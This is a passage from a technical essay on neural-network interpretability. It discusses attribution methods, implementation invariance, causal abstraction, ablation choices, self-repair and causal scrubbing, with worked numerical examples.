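LRP scores can depend on how a network groups a multiplication, even though the grouping doesn't change the output. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) gives an example in which the product of three inputs is 24, using a version of LRP that splits the score equally at each multiplication. If the network computes (x1·x2)·x3, then x3 receives 12 and the other two receive 6 each. If it computes x1·(x2·x3), x1 receives the 12.

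*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a more worrying case. The experimenters start with an image classifier whose output has no connection to certain regions of the image. They then insert a layer with two extra neurons that collect activations from those regions, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign. The two contributions cancel, so the function stays the same. But a common LRP rule follows only positive contributions, so it now assigns almost all the credit to regions that have no effect on the output. This is the cancelling network from earlier in a realistic setting. The extra neurons do carry values from those regions, but a user who takes the map to show which parts of the image affect the output will be wrong.

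Defenders of LRP can reply that it was never meant to be purely functional. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) describes such methods as passing messages through the network, which makes them depend on its structure by design. It recommends first rewriting the network in a standard form, for example by merging two consecutive linear steps into one. This removes only the structural differences that the standard form covers.

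### Equal functions don't settle the scores

Methods that use only a network's inputs and outputs satisfy the axiom automatically, as *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) notes. But many methods satisfy it, and they can give different results for the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with a method from economics that switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages each input's effect over all possible orders. For min(x1, x2), the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients assign the whole change to x1, while the averaging method assigns ½ to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective.

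They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind to satisfy certain further axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later researchers found counterexamples to this claim, and proves uniqueness from different sets of axioms instead. A survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), concludes that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Some methods require choices beyond the axioms. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) proves implementation invariance for a method that also uses a causal graph of the input features. The proof holds the graph fixed, and a different graph can change the scores.

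Even someone who knows a function completely can't say how much an input matters without choosing a measure. The function does determine how the output would change if the input changed, but attribution scores can be a poor guide to this. In the example of 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the input x = 2 has an attribution of 1, yet lowering it to 1.5 doesn't change the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a general result of this kind for methods that satisfy completeness and a linearity condition, including integrated gradients. For moderately rich classes of models, and without strong further assumptions, these methods' scores aren't guaranteed to let a user predict the model's response to changed inputs better than by guessing. A user with access to the model can instead run it on the changed input.

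### Hidden units

Networks A and B both compute the absolute value, but an invariant measure leaves out how they differ internally. With baseline 0 and input 3, the slope of |x| is 1 along the whole path, so integrated gradients give x a score of 3 in both networks. The shared unit h contributes 3 to A's output and 6 to B's, but a list with one score per input doesn't include these contributions. A method that added an entry for h would have to report different values for A and B, which would violate implementation invariance.

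Sundararajan and colleagues state that work on attribution aims to understand a network's input-output behaviour, and acknowledge that they haven't addressed "the logic employed by the network". An attribution map therefore doesn't show the network's mechanism. This follows from the method's design, and it would be unfair to call it a flaw.

### Agreement on which inputs?

Implementation invariance guarantees equal attributions only for networks that agree on all inputs. Network A and a network that copies x agree on every number from 0 upwards. With baseline 0 and input 3, both receive an attribution of 3. With baseline −1 and the same input, the attributions differ because the output rises by 2 in A and by 4 in the copying network. Similarly, the slope at a photograph depends on the network's outputs for slightly altered versions of it, including versions that no camera would produce. Two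 networks could therefore agree on every real photograph and still receive different attributions.

Anyone who claims that two networks agree should therefore say on which inputs, and three sets of inputs are easy to confuse. Testers can check agreement on test data completely because the list of inputs is finite, but a test set can miss a great deal, as the backdoor in the house-number reader showed. People usually care about agreement on all realistic inputs, but nobody can list every photograph that a network may encounter, and the range grows as people find new uses for the network. The third set is every input that the format allows. For addition modulo 59 there are only 3,481 pairs of numbers, and a computer can try them all, but there are more than 10^1,888 possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, most of which look like noise.

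Researchers can sometimes prove that two networks' outputs agree over a whole region of inputs instead of sampling it. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) compared image classifiers with circuits inside them. They fixed all neurons or filters outside a circuit at zero and connected the circuit and the full network to the same input. They then used a verifier, a program that checks a mathematical property of a network, to determine whether any input within a small distance of the sample images could make the two outputs differ by more than a set tolerance.

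Circuits that Hadad and colleagues selected by testing sampled inputs often failed this check. They stayed within the tolerance over the whole region in 46.5% of cases for CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects and animals), 27.6% for traffic signs, 19.2% for handwritten digits and 9.5% for TaxiNet, another set of real-world images. When Hadad and colleagues used the verifier during the search, every circuit passed. These circuits were 2% to 26% larger on average, and each took between 3 and 50 minutes to find instead of less than a second. The proofs cover small neighbourhoods of the sample images, which is far less than all realistic inputs, and verifiers can't yet handle the largest models.

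### Subcircuits of an XOR network

The blog series "Which Circuit is it?" examines the problem in a network small enough to search completely. The network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of two neurons each and uses tanh activations. A positive logit counts as 1 and a negative logit as 0. The experimenters enumerated all the subcircuits, each of which keeps some neurons and connections and removes the rest. The full network has ten connections, so there are at most 1,024 ways to keep or remove them.

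Several subcircuits answered correctly on all four binary inputs, and many of these weren't contained in one another. The experimenters considered choosing the subcircuit with the fewest connections, but two subcircuits could have the same neurons, the same number of connections and perfect accuracy, yet be wired differently. To keep the comparison manageable, they used only the most fully connected subcircuit for each set of neurons.

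They tried to break the tie with other inputs. First they added random noise to the four binary inputs. Then they multiplied inputs to move them far from the training data, for example turning (0, 1) into (0, 10), for which they took 1 to be the right answer. They ran these tests on two versions of the network, one trained with input noise of standard deviation 0.2 and the other with 0.001.

In the network trained with more noise, the leading candidates were subcircuits 34 and 44. All the subcircuits began to disagree with the full network when the test inputs were noisy, and which of the two leaders matched it better depended on the measure. Near (0, 0), the logits of subcircuit 34 followed the full network's less closely than those of 44, but its answers of 0 or 1 matched the network's more often. The rescaled inputs didn't show which was better either. *poking and editing the circuits*,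 a later post in the series, says the experimenters couldn't determine which subcircuit was the better explanation, and turns to interventions instead.

The network trained with almost no noise produced larger differences between subcircuits, but still no consistent ranking. Subcircuit 44 withstood noise better than subcircuit 47, while 47 extrapolated better. Some subcircuits even outperformed the full network on noisy inputs. The experimenters attribute these results to training without noise, which constrains the network only at the four binary inputs. Its behaviour on other inputs depends on the path that training happened to take, and the subcircuits vary widely there. They suggest that behavioural tests of subcircuits are more reliable when the full network is closer to the ideal XOR boundary, but call this pattern suggestive, not conclusive. They are right to be cautious, since the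 comparison rests on one logic gate in a tiny network.

The subcircuits that outperform the full network also show a problem with judging subcircuits by whether their answers are correct. If the network gives the wrong answer on a noisy input, a subcircuit that gives the right one is a worse description of the network on that input than one that makes the same error. A test on rescaled inputs can likewise favour the subcircuit that best fits the task over the one that best fits the network.

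### Is agreement necessary?

The series concludes that behavioural agreement is necessary but not sufficient for identifying the right subcircuit. But agreement is necessary only on the inputs an explanation is meant to cover, so an account of how the network handles the four binary inputs can be correct even if it disagrees with the network at (0, 10). Some correct explanations make no prediction about outputs. For example, "The unit h computes the positive part of x" is true of both A and B, but does not describe what either network does with h.

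The measured agreement also depends on the values the experimenter substitutes for the removed neurons. *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* reports that details like this strongly affected the results in tests of three published language-model circuits. Under a more precise method, two of the circuits, including one for indirect-object identification, matched their models much less closely than earlier work had reported. A poor match may therefore result from the replacement values rather than from a flaw in the proposed circuit.

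### Too few inputs, or too little information in the function

Behavioural agreement can fail to identify a mechanism because the tests cover too few inputs, or because several mechanisms are compatible with the same function, even when that function is completely known. The series mostly relies on the first problem, arguing that any domain can be expanded to a larger one. This is true when inputs can be any real numbers, but many domains are finite, so the expansion eventually ends.

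The XOR subcircuits can illustrate either problem, depending on the choice of domain and output. If the domain is the four binary inputs and the output is an answer of 0 or 1, the experimenters have already tested every input. The subcircuits with perfect accuracy are extensionally equal to the full network, and no further test within that domain could distinguish them. If the domain is all pairs of real numbers and the output is the logit, the subcircuits behave differently. More tests would reveal further differences, but someone would still have to decide which regions of the plane matter most.

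Under certain conditions, a tanh network's complete input-output function determines its architecture and parameters almost entirely. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, describe a result by Charles Fefferman for tanh networks in which each neuron connects to all neurons in the next layer. The biases in a layer must be non-zero and differ in absolute value, the weights must all be non-zero, and certain ratios between weights must not equal certain fractions. The function on all real inputs then fixes the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, and every weight and bias, except for two kinds of change that leave the function the same. Neurons can be reordered, and the signs of a neuron's bias and of its incoming and outgoing weights can all be flipped, because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t).

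The weights of a fully connected network, if drawn at random from a continuous range, meet Fefferman's conditions with probability 1. The XOR network therefore very probably meets them, and so does a subcircuit that drops some neurons but keeps all the connections among the rest. Because the subcircuit has fewer neurons, the theorem implies that it can't have the same logits as the full network everywhere on the plane. Each such subcircuit is only an approximation, which helps to explain why the ranking changes with the region that the experimenters test.

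The theorem means that in some cases, knowing the function and the type of network is enough to determine the intensional dependences. It offers little help in practice, partly because it assumes exact outputs for infinitely many inputs. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020) extend the result to tanh networks with arbitrary connections in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*. They stress that the ambiguity can only grow if one knows the function only on a finite sample, and they don't provide a procedure for recovering the network.

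The choice of activation function also matters. Vlačić and Bölcskei consider the clipped ReLU, ρ(t) = min(1, max(0, t)), which satisfies

ρ(t) = ½ρ(2t) + ½ρ(2t − 1).

At t = 0.7, for example, the left side is 0.7 and the right side is ½ · 1 + ½ · 0.4 = 0.7. One can therefore replace a single neuron with two that respond to different ranges of t, then split one of those again, and so on indefinitely. All the resulting networks compute the same function for every real input. Ordinary ReLU networks such as A and B can also compute the same function by different mechanisms.

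A Boolean circuit from Hadad and colleagues shows that the choice can remain open even within a single known network. The circuit has two binary inputs, x1 and x2, and six nodes, and its output is 1 when an odd number of the nodes are 1. Node v1 carries x2, nodes v2 and v3 carry x1, nodes v4 and v5 carry the XOR of x1 and x2, and node v6 is always 0. The contributions of v2 and v3 cancel, as do those of v4 and v5, so the output always equals x2. Node v1 alone produces the same output, and so do v2 and v4 together, because x1 cancels in their XOR. These two subcircuits share no nodes, yet both match the full circuit on all four possible inputs.

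In the full circuit, flipping any one of the six nodes changes whether the number of 1s is odd, and so flips the output. The output therefore depends intensionally on all six nodes, including v6, which is 0 on every input. A preference for smaller circuits would select v1, the smallest subcircuit with perfect agreement, and leave out the other five nodes.

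## How is dependence on an intermediate state defined and measured?

An experimenter has to intervene on Hadad and colleagues' circuit to find out that its output depends on all six nodes, because on an ordinary run the input sets every node's value. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) accordingly does not count research that only tests inputs and outputs, or only correlates internal activations with them, as "mechanistic" in the narrowest technical sense. An experimenter who intervenes also has to choose which states to change and which values to give them, and these choices can reverse the result.

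### Causal models in symbols

Geiger and colleagues define a causal model as a pair

M = (V, F).

V is the set of variables, and F contains the functions, called mechanisms, that compute their values. If the model has no loops, the mechanisms determine one value for each variable, and Run(M) is the list of these values.

A hard intervention i replaces the mechanisms of some variables with constants and leaves all the others alone. The result is a new model, M_i, and Run(M_i) lists its values. An interchange intervention is a hard intervention that takes its constants from another run. The experimenter chooses a base input b and a source input s, runs the network on s, records the value h(s) of some state, and writes it into the run on b. In the notation for networks, the output is

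N[h ← h(s)](b).

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a more general version in which several states can each take their value from a different source. They also state when one variable is a parent of another. Y is a parent of X if there are a setting z of all the other variables and two values y and y′ such that

F_X(z, y) ≠ F_X(z, y′).

This is the condition for extensional dependence, applied to the mechanism of a single variable. A causal model therefore doesn't specify how each mechanism computes its output. For example, if one variable has the mechanism |x|, the model can't represent the difference between networks A and B.

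### When a simple model abstracts a network

Let L be a network and H a simpler causal model that someone proposes as an explanation of it. The comparison needs two translations. One, τ, turns a complete list of L's values into a list of H's values. The other, ω, turns interventions on L into interventions on H. The pair (τ, ω) is an exact transformation if

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every permitted intervention i on L. In other words, we can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the simple model, and we must end up with the same values. Feeding in an input is itself an intervention on the input variables. If the permitted interventions include all the inputs, an exact transformation therefore requires the right outputs on ordinary runs as well.

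Constructive abstraction restricts the translation. Each variable X in H gets a group Π_X of variables in L, and the groups don't overlap. A map π_X turns the values of the group into a value of X. Any variable of L that belongs to no group is left out of the explanation. Together the maps determine τ and ω, and H is a constructive abstraction of L if the pair (τ, ω) is an exact transformation.

The maps may be partial, meaning they can leave some network states without a translation. But Geiger and colleagues point out that the maps always cover the states needed for interchange interventions, because every such state arises on some input.

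### A network that compares two pairs

Psychologists use a task in which a person or animal sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Two circles next to two squares count as alike, and so do a circle and a square next to a star and a moon. The XNOR circuit solves this task. Gates B1 and B2 each return 1 for a matching pair, and C compares the two results.

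Geiger and colleagues show that this circuit is a constructive abstraction of their thirteen-variable ReLU network. The first row of the network computes the differences within each pair:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1),
h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3).

The second row combines them:

k1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), k2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2),
k3 = ReLU(h1 + h2), k4 = ReLU(h3 + h4).

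The output is

y = ReLU(k1 + k2 − 0.99·k3 − 0.99·k4).

At most one of h1 and h2 is positive, so their sum is p = |x1 − x2|. Similarly, h3 + h4 is q = |x3 − x4|, and the whole network reduces to

y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)).

With inputs of 0 or 1, y is 0.01 if exactly one pair matches and 0 otherwise. The minus signs before 0.99 are essential because, with plus signs, two non-matching pairs would give 1.98 and the network would wrongly classify the pairs as unlike each other. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also subtract the corresponding terms in their formula for a larger version of the network.

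The alignment map assigns h1 and h2 to gate B1, which is 1 if they are equal. It assigns h3 and h4 to B2 in the same way, and y to C, which is 1 if y is 0 or less. The explanation does not include the four k units. In one example, the base input is (1, 1, 1, 0), where only the first pair matches, and the source input is (1, 0, 0, 0), where only the second pair matches. The interchange intervention replaces the values of h1 and h2 in the base run with their values from the source run.

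| Run | h1, h2 | h3, h4 | y | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Source (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Base, with h1 and h2 from source | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the network behaves as if neither pair matched. The circuit does the same when we set B1 to 0, so the two behave alike in a situation that the base input doesn't contain.

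One successful intervention doesn't establish the abstraction, but here we can check every possible intervention. On binary inputs, each pair of h units takes the values (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the rest of the network uses only their sum. So p and q are always 0 or 1, whatever the sources, and the network's output matches the circuit's for all four combinations. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues checked a larger hand-built network by computer. Each input is four shapes, each of one of three kinds, so there are 81 possible inputs. There are 6,561 ways to pair a base with a source for one gate, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and separate sources for both gates.

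The result holds only for the states and inputs it covers. Suppose we set h1 and h2 both to 1, which no input does. Because they are equal, the alignment map maps them to a match, but their sum is 2. If the second pair matches, y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, so the network outputs "unlike" where the circuit outputs "alike". The abstraction can also fail for inputs other than 0 and 1. On (200, 0, 1, 0), neither pair matches, so the circuit outputs "alike", but y is 199 − 0.99 · 201 = 0.01 and the network outputs "unlike".

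### Measuring approximate agreement

A simple model will rarely match a trained network exactly, so researchers often report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interchange interventions for which the network and the model give the same output. If the source is always the same as the base, the interventions change nothing, and the score measures behavioural agreement, the proportion of inputs on which the two agree.

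Another example from Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues shows what the interventions with different inputs add. A small network returns the larger of two positive numbers, x1 and x2. It computes d1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), d2 = ReLU(x2 − x1) and t = ReLU(x1 + x2), and returns half their sum. They simplify the network by dropping t, merging d1 and d2 into one variable, and reducing that variable to a bit w, which records whether x1 is at least as large as x2. The simplified model returns x1 if w is 1 and x2 if w is 0. They prove that these three kinds of step (ignoring variables, merging variables and merging values) are enough to build any alignment.

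The simplified model gives the right maximum for every pair and is presented as a constructive abstraction of the network, but it fails an interchange intervention. With (1, 3) as the base and (6, 1) as the source, d1 is 5 and d2 is 0 on the source. When these values are written into the base run, where t is 4, the network returns (5 + 0 + 4)/2 = 4.5. The simplified model sets w to 1 and returns x1, which is 1. The network adds the size of the difference, while the simplified model only uses its sign to choose between the two inputs. The simplification would have been exact without its last step, which reduces d1 and d2 to a single bit.

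### Intensional dependence as extensional dependence of a larger function

An intervention on h gives the network a second argument. Write F(x, h) for the output on input x when we set h to a given value, whatever value x itself would have produced. For the two absolute-value networks,

F_A(x, h) = h + ReLU(−x),
F_B(x, h) = 2h − x.

The network's output depends intensionally on h at some input exactly when F depends extensionally on its second argument. We can therefore treat intensional dependence as extensional dependence of a larger function that also takes intermediate states as inputs.

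An undisturbed run only ever uses the pairs (x, h) in which h = ReLU(x). On these pairs both functions return |x|. On all other pairs they differ, since subtracting one from the other gives

F_B(x, h) − F_A(x, h) = h − ReLU(x).

B's output exceeds A's by as much as h exceeds its natural value. If we take h = 3 from a run on x = 3 and write it into a run on x = −2, network A returns 3 + 2 = 5 and network B returns 6 + 2 = 8. Without intervention, h can equal 3, but not when x = −2.

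The earlier objection, that an intervention can put a network into a state it never reaches by itself, concerns the domain of F. If the domain contains only pairs of x and h that occur naturally, A and B are extensionally equal even as functions of x and h, and the intensional difference disappears. Interchange interventions use a larger domain, and interventions that set h to arbitrary numbers use an even larger one.

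When we claim intensional dependence, we also need to state which variables we chose, because the choice can change the result. If we had intervened on the final sum s instead of on h, both networks would have had the same larger function, F(x, s) = s. In the cancelling network y = x1 + p + q, the output depends on p and on q separately. But if we treat their sum r = p + q as one variable, r is 0 on every input, so an interchange intervention always replaces 0 with 0 and the output never changes.

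### Choosing the variables

A poor choice of variables can make a correct explanation fail. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* — a title that already describes the problem — works through a network

 that has perfect accuracy on ordinary inputs but fails an interchange intervention. The paper, from 2023, concludes that the proposed algorithm isn't a constructive abstraction of the network under that particular alignment, which leaves open whether another alignment would work.

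A network from Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues shows how this can happen. It returns 1 if both of its binary inputs are 1, and its two hidden units hold the inputs after a rotation by 20°:

u1 = 0.94·x1 + 0.34·x2, u2 = −0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2.

The last step undoes the rotation, adds the results and checks whether the sum is 2. One hypothesis is that u1 stands for x1 and u2 for x2. We can test it with the base input (0, 1) and the source input (1, 1). If u1 stood for x1, copying u1 from the source into the base run should make the network return 1, as it does for (1, 1). But the sum is about 2.2, so the network returns 0. If we rotate the hidden values back by 20° and then copy the first coordinate from the source, the sum is 2 and the network returns 1.

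Trained networks can behave in the same way. Geiger and colleagues report that they found no groups of neurons corresponding to B1 and B2 in a network trained on the task with two pairs. After they rotated a hidden layer, however, the circuit was an abstraction of the network.

They also describe a stranger circuit, in which a node D1 compares the first pair, as B1 does, and a node D2 computes the answer to the whole task directly from the four inputs. The output copies D2. Changing D1 alone has no effect, so the output doesn't depend on it. Yet we can recover B1 and B2 from the two nodes, since B1 is D1 and B2 is 1 exactly when D1 equals D2. To imitate setting B1 to 0, we have to set D1 to 0 and also replace D2's mechanism with one that returns 1 when the third and fourth inputs differ.

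Whether this circuit really compares the two pairs and then compares the results depends on whether such a replacement counts as an intervention on part of the circuit. Geiger and colleagues leave this question open. If any translation is allowed, nearly every algorithm is an abstraction of nearly every network that solves the task.

### Zero, mean and resampled values

Researchers often want to know whether a component matters before they have any idea what it computes. They ablate it, replacing its output with a value that is meant to carry no information about the current input. The usual choices are:

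- Zero ablation writes 0.
- Mean ablation writes the component's average output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes this average from 20,000 samples, separately for each position in the text.
- Resample ablation writes the component's output on another input, which makes it an interchange intervention.
- Optimal ablation writes whichever constant does the least damage to the model's performance.

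*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect 0 to be a neutral value for a component. The absolute-value networks show how much the choice of value can matter. Suppose the only inputs are 3 and −3, so h is 3 on one and 0 on the other, and its mean is 1.5. Without an intervention, both networks return 3 on both inputs.

| Value written into h | A at x = 3 | B at x = 3 | A at x = −3 | B at x = −3 |
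|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean (1.5) | 1.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Value on the other input | 0 | −3 | 6 | 9 |

At x = −3, zero ablation changes nothing, so an experimenter who tried only that would conclude that the output doesn't depend on h. The other two replacements show that it does. Mean ablation changes the output on each input, but the average of the two outputs stays at 3 in both networks, so an experimenter who recorded only the average would miss the effect.

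The appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a post that proposes a way to test hypotheses about networks, gives three reasons for preferring resampled values. One is that zero and mean ablation can put a component into a state that no input produces. For instance, if a component places numbers around a circle, their mean is at the centre, where there are no numbers. Another is that performance in such states can be unpredictable. If a model happens to give higher answers when an unimportant component is set to its mean, mean ablation will seem to harm the model on data where it usually guesses too high and to improve it where it usually guesses too low.

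The third reason is that a constant removes variation that the model may rely on. The appendix illustrates this with a model with three modules, M1, M2 and M3, trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The model normally uses M1 and M2, but if M2 is off, it uses M3 instead and does almost as well.

Suppose M2 and M3 both output 1 or −1 and always agree, and the model adds M2's value to M1's unless M2 is 0, in which case it adds M3's. Zero ablation of M2 then leaves the output unchanged. If 1 and −1 are equally common, mean ablation also leaves it unchanged, but resample ablation gives M2 the wrong sign half the time, and the output is then wrong by 2.

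Both results are true of F. The zero ablation shows that the model doesn't need M2, and the resample ablation shows that the model uses M2 when it's available. The output depends intensionally on M2, because the definition requires only one value of M2 that changes the output. A null result from zero ablation rules out a change only when M2 is set to zero.

Resampling replaces a component's value with one that is natural for that component, but the new value may not naturally occur with the values in the rest of the network, as with h = 3 and x = −2. The new value also carries information about the wrong input, which can reduce performance more than removing the information would. A large drop in performance may therefore overstate the effect of losing the component.

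The choice of replacement matters most when experimenters replace nearly all of a model's components. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested sets of components that its method identified as responsible for a language model's predictions. When the experiment removed only those components, zero, mean and resample ablation gave results within seven percentage points of one another. When it kept only those components and replaced all the others, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values. The gap is plausibly larger in the second test because it puts many more artificial values into the network.

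### Backups and self-repair

The three-module example shows how a backup can hide the contribution of the component that produced the output. Language models show similar behavior. A 2022 study of GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect-object identification found backup heads, which are attention heads that have a stronger effect after an experimenter removes others. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports the same pattern in factual recall. When the experimenters ablated one attention layer, another layer's effect increased and made up for some of the loss. The result was surprising because no one ablates a model in ordinary use, so the capacity to compensate looks like a waste of parameters. It also raised the question of whether the layer that acts in the intact network or the parts that compensate for it are responsible for the output.

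In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual attention heads in several families of models, using text from the full training distribution instead of one narrow task, and found self-repair. Later components didn't fully restore the head's direct effect, though the amount of repair varied widely between prompts and sometimes exceeded what the ablation had removed.

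Researchers have identified two mechanisms that can make a score fall by less than a head's contribution when that head is removed. One is a normalisation step near the output, which divides the model's internal vector by a measure of its size. Suppose a head contributes 3 to a score, all other components contribute 6, and the model divides the total by 10. The score is 0.9. If removing the head also reduces the divisor to 8, the score becomes 6/8 = 0.75, instead of the 0.6 it would be with the original divisor. The score falls by half as much, although the other components still contribute 6. The other mechanism involves small groups of neurons that partly cancel a head's contribution and stop doing so when the head is removed.

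Cancellation can look like self-repair when a component is removed. Suppose a component c contributes its own value to the output, and a later unit r contributes −0.7c. If c = 10, the output is 10 − 7 = 3. Setting c to 0 removes a direct contribution of 10, but r rises from −7 to 0, so the output falls by only 3. An experimenter could describe this as 70% self-repair, even though r's contribution is −0.7c both before and after the change.

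Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. They had four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judge whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the difference in scores between the right and wrong answers.

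Instead of deleting the core's signal, they varied it gradually. If a core neuron has the value a(x) on a statement and a(x′) on its partner, they set it to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)·Δ, with m = (a(x) + a(x′))/2 and Δ = a(x′) − a(x).

A dose λ of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 puts it halfway between its values on the two statements, and −1 sets it to its value on the partner statement. On this scale, zero ablation can be a very large intervention. If a neuron's value is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, setting it to 0 on the true statement is a dose of −3. This reverses the difference between true and false and triples its size instead of removing it.

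They then measured the contribution of later units at each dose, by giving a unit the value it had on the partner statement and recording how much the right answer's lead fell. The contribution was close to a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r·λ.

The term own_r is the part of the contribution that doesn't vary with the core, and the slope γ_r measures how strongly the unit responds to the core. A unit with a negative slope is called a counterweight, and its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. In the Gemma model, one counterweight's contribution went from −2.1, which counted against the right answer, to +3.9. Of the 81 later units that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. In GPT-2 Small's indirect-object circuit, the contributions of seven of ten heads followed a straight line, and all seven heads were counterweights.

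We should expect a straight line if a unit computes a fixed linear function of the core, as r does in the arithmetic example. A unit that switched on only after the core had failed would stay flat and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines at three doses, and these also predicted the results at doses in between, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model. This is good evidence that much of the compensation in their experiments was already present, as opposition, before any ablation.

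This is weaker evidence for self-repair in general. The researchers acknowledge that, because the intermediate doses lie between those used to fit the lines, the test shows a smooth response but doesn't rule out other smooth curves. The response levels off beyond a dose of −1. They chose units whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the share of counterweights may not be as high among other units. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined, but Rushing and Nanda measured different components on much more varied text.

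*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) instead treats compensation as a reorganisation of the network. Its method removes a known circuit and tests which remaining components have become important, so that researchers can include these backups in their explanation. The paper argues that an explanation of a self-repairing model must describe how causal responsibility shifts when the main circuit fails, because a circuit found in the intact model may not explain the damaged one.

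We can distinguish the two accounts by extending F to two intermediate states, F(x, h1, h2). In the arithmetic example, changing r has the same effect on the output whatever the value of c, so r is not a backup. In the three-module model, changing M3 has no effect unless M2 is 0, so M3 is a true backup, and an experimenter who changes one module at a time will never find it. The network that takes the majority of three copies has the same structure, because two copies must be flipped to reverse the output.

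Finding every such dependence would require intervening on every combination of states, which quickly becomes impractical. A network with 144 attention heads has 10,296 pairs and far more groups of three or more. Starting from a known circuit makes the search manageable, though it can miss backups for components that no one has yet identified.

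## Can causal scrubbing tell apart hypotheses that compute the same function?

When an experimenter resamples a component in causal scrubbing, the hypothesis under test determines which other input the new value comes from. If two activations mean the same thing according to the hypothesis, exchanging them shouldn't affect the network's performance, and the method makes as many such exchanges as it can in a single run. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published the method in *Causal scrubbing* in 2022. The method's rules for stating a hypothesis rely on extensional equality.

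### How the method works

The behaviour to explain is the average of some function f over a dataset D. Usually f includes the network's loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer is. A hypothesis then has three parts:

- G is a computational graph of the network that computes f.
- I is a simpler graph whose nodes compute things a person can understand.
- c is a correspondence that matches each node of I with a different node of G, so that every edge in I has a matching edge in G.

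Unlike an alignment map, c only pairs up nodes and doesn't translate activations into values.

In one example, the input is three numbers. Node A is supposed to represent whether the first number is greater than 3, node B whether the second is, and node D whether at least one of them is. Under this hypothesis, the third number doesn't matter, and neither does a node C that also feeds into D. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so we may exchange A's activations between these two inputs, and D's as well. We may not exchange B's, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. C's activation may come from any input.

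The algorithm applies this reasoning from the output backwards:

1. Draw a reference input x from D and start at the output node.
2. For each parent of the node that has a counterpart in I, draw a new input on which the counterpart has the same value as on x.
3. Compute that parent's activation by repeating the procedure, with the new input as the reference.
4. For all parents without a counterpart, draw one random input and use their activations on it.
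5. Run the node on the activations collected in this way.

The algorithm repeats this for many reference inputs and averages the results to get the scrubbed loss. If a node affects the output along two paths, the algorithm computes it separately for each, possibly from different inputs. In tests of one hypothesis about a small transformer, a single run combined up to 51 inputs. In the worst case, computing time grows exponentially with the size of I.

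To put losses on a common scale, the researchers calculate the share of the loss recovered:

(L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_network).

L_shuffled is the loss when the network's outputs are randomly paired with the wrong labels. A result of 100% means scrubbing left the average loss unchanged.

The small transformer classified sequences of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. A hypothesis about which attention heads mattered recovered 88% of the loss when combined with one account of how some of them worked, 84% with another account, and 72% with both. More specific hypotheses permit more exchanges, so they can fail in more ways. Even the 72% makes the result look better than it is, because the scrubbed loss was 1.22, while a model that always gave a 26% chance of balance, the true share in the data, would have had a loss of 0.57. A few months later, one of the researchers admitted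 to not really knowing what these percentages mean.

### Rewriting the graph

G only has to be extensionally equal to f on D. It doesn't have to be the graph in which the network was built. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* always allows replacing f with another function that has the same outputs.

Many such rewrites are useful. A researcher can copy a node that serves two purposes, merge several nodes that compute one feature, or write an activation a as b + (a − b). The researchers used this last rewrite to study induction heads, which predict that whatever followed a word earlier in the text will follow it again. Some heads in the layer below attended almost entirely to copies of the current word. The researchers split the output of each such head into the output it would have produced by attending only to the current position, and a remainder. They could then resample the remainder alone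 to test whether it mattered.

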